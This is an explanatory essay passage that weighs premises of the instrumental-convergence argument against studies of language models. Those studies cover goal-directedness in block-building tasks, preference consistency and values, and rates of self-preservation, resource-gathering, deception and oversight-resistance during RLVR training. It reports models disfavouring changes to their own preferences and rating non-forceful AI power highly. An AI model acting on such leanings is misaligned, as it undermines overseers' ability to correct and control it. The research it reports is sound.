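A model that acts at random scores 0 for goal-directedness, and one that makes full use of its abilities scores 1, even if those abilities are poor. Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of five blocks. Picking blocks at random would give 15 centimetres on average, and measuring them as well as the model can would give 17. If the model's tower is 16 centimetres tall, its score is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5.

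The blocks existed only in text, and each was between 5 and 10 centimetres high. A model could measure a block any number of times, but each measurement had a random error of about 10 per cent. In other tasks, the model had to sort the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In one version, a fifth of its actions went wrong at random and passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted it. Everitt and colleagues gave these tasks to eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with three, four or five blocks and 30 runs each. They also tested each model's skills separately, for example by asking only for the height of one block, and then simulated how well a builder with those skills would do.

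Most models did not make full use of their abilities, and even the best appeared to fall slightly short in tasks that required measuring. Every model measured a block fewer times when it needed the height to build a tower than when its only task was to find the height. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, remarked that it should probably measure them again, and built a worse tower without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little.

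These models therefore did not satisfy the robot argument's opening premise, even in a game with at most five blocks. The models ranked in roughly the same order across the tasks, so some systems seem to be more goal-directed than others. Everitt and colleagues ran the tests in March and April 2025, and later models may score higher.

Everitt and colleagues also pointed out that they had tested only the goal in the instructions. A model's developers may have trained it to keep its answers short, and it might then stop measuring for the sake of brevity. Rothbard's entrepreneur and his nephew raise the same problem. If we count brevity among the model's goals, we can say that it maximized its psychic profit however badly it built the tower. Everitt and colleagues avoided this by fixing the goal before the model started, as an economist does when she assumes that firms seek money. They could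 then find that a model fell short of the goal, which would be impossible if the goal were psychic profit.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) includes tests of this kind. The agent coped with changes to the task that left the difficulty the same, and with tasks that involved intermediate goals, but irrelevant cues that resembled goals affected its behavior, which counts against the premise that an agent keeps to a single goal. The paper also uses probes, simple programs that try to read particular information from a model's internal numbers, to check whether the agent represented anything relevant to its goal before and after it reasoned. Mises and Rothbard had no such way to check a person's purposes.

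### Do models have consistent preferences?

The AI argument also assumes that a system's preferences fit together well enough to count as a goal. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested this on 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed each model two descriptions at a time and made it choose one, then repeated the questions with the order reversed.

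They then looked for cycles, in which a model prefers a to b, b to c and c to a. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. The largest models produced cycles in fewer than 1 per cent of sets.

Mises could always explain a cycle in a person's choices by saying that the person's ranking had changed between them. This explanation is much less plausible for a model, because each question can go to an identical copy with no memory of the others. Researchers can therefore count a cycle as a real inconsistency.

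Repeating the question also helps with the puzzle about indifference, which a single choice between two sweaters can't settle. If a model chooses each option half the time, whatever their order, it is natural to call it indifferent. Mazeika and colleagues gave every option x an average value μₓ and a spread σₓ, and assumed that

P(model picks x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μ_y) / √(σₓ² + σ_y²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a quantity with a standard normal distribution falls below z. If the averages are equal, the probability is one half. If x is ahead by 1 and each σ² is 0.5, the model picks x about 84 per cent of the time. This description fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones.

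They asked further questions that bear on other premises of the AI argument:

- **Means and ends.** In 20 small scenarios, an intermediate situation led to a good outcome with some probability, such as 70 or 20 per cent. Larger models rated the intermediate situations more nearly as someone would who valued them for where they led. The pattern disappeared when the probabilities were unrealistic.
- **Keeping one's goal.** Larger models gave lower ratings to futures in which their own preferences had reversed, especially their strong ones. Mazeika and colleagues noted that this does not show that models resist such changes.
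- **Power.** Models gave moderately high ratings to outcomes that would give an AI power without force, and the ratings did not rise with the size of the model. Larger models tended strongly to reject power that depends on force, with some exceptions.
- **The future.** Offered 1,000 dollars now or another sum in up to 60 months, GPT-4o discounted the future hyperbolically, so that later delays cost proportionally less than early ones.

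The kind of discounting matters because the robot resists shutdown only if the days after it count for enough. Suppose a model discounts money by half when it is delayed ten months. With a constant monthly discount rate, money 60 months away is worth (1/2)⁶, or about 1.6 per cent, of its present value. With the hyperbolic formula 1/(1 + 0.1n), where n is the delay in months, it is worth 1/7, or about 14 per cent, which is about nine times as much.

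Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models in a meaningful sense. They have good evidence that larger models give consistent answers, but almost all of their evidence is answers to questions, and Rothbard's objection to questionnaires applies equally to a model that picks between two sentences. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a burning museum, the largest models named their own top-ranked option only somewhat more than 60 per cent of the time.

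An agent can also have a consistent ranking and still do the kind of half-hearted measuring that Everitt and colleagues found. For example, Mises's man in the armchair may firmly prefer a dry carpet but not get up to shut the window.

The study gives another reason to discount the good moral answer that Thorstad got from GPT-4o about cancer research. Mazeika and colleagues inferred from GPT-4o's choices that it valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American ones, but it may deny such preferences when asked directly. If so, one direct question is a poor guide to a model's values, though many forced choices may not be much better.

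### Does rewarding success change the means?

Defenders of instrumental convergence fear that training which rewards only success will favor any plan that succeeds. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested one form of this claim in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*. In RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the model's result on a problem, and training strengthens whatever led to a correct one. They studied OLMo-3, a family of language models with openly available copies saved at different stages of training, and measured how often each copy showed instrumental behavior, such as self-preservation, gathering resources, deceiving people and resisting oversight.

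| Stage of training | Share of instrumental behavior |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers, before RLVR | 25.0 per cent |
| Around step 200 of RLVR | 46.1 per cent |
| End of RLVR | 11.8 per cent |

Rewarding success would have appeared to nearly double the behavior if researchers had compared only the first two checkpoints, and to halve it if they had compared only the first and last. Economists often have data from only two dates, as Card and Krueger did in New Jersey, but saved checkpoints let researchers examine the time in between.

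The result counts against the premise that rewarding success makes systems steadily more inclined to seek power. In a preliminary comparison using a larger, 32-billion-parameter version of the model, the rate also fell, from 35.5 to 22.4 per cent. But these results cover only one family of models and one set of tests, and the judges who classified the answers agreed only moderately, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Alparslan and colleagues give no reason to expect the final rate to be as low in other models.

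The experiment also doesn't cover the case that worries the defenders most. A model gains little from deceiving anyone or gathering resources if its training consists of short problems whose answers a program can check. Someone could train copies of one model on long tasks, such as running a small simulated business, and let extra money and access raise the reward for some copies but not for others. If the copies that benefit from extra resources also start to seek them in unrelated tasks, that would be evidence for the premise. If they seek them only where doing so raises their reward, the developers would still have to watch those tasks closely but would have less reason to expect the behavior elsewhere.
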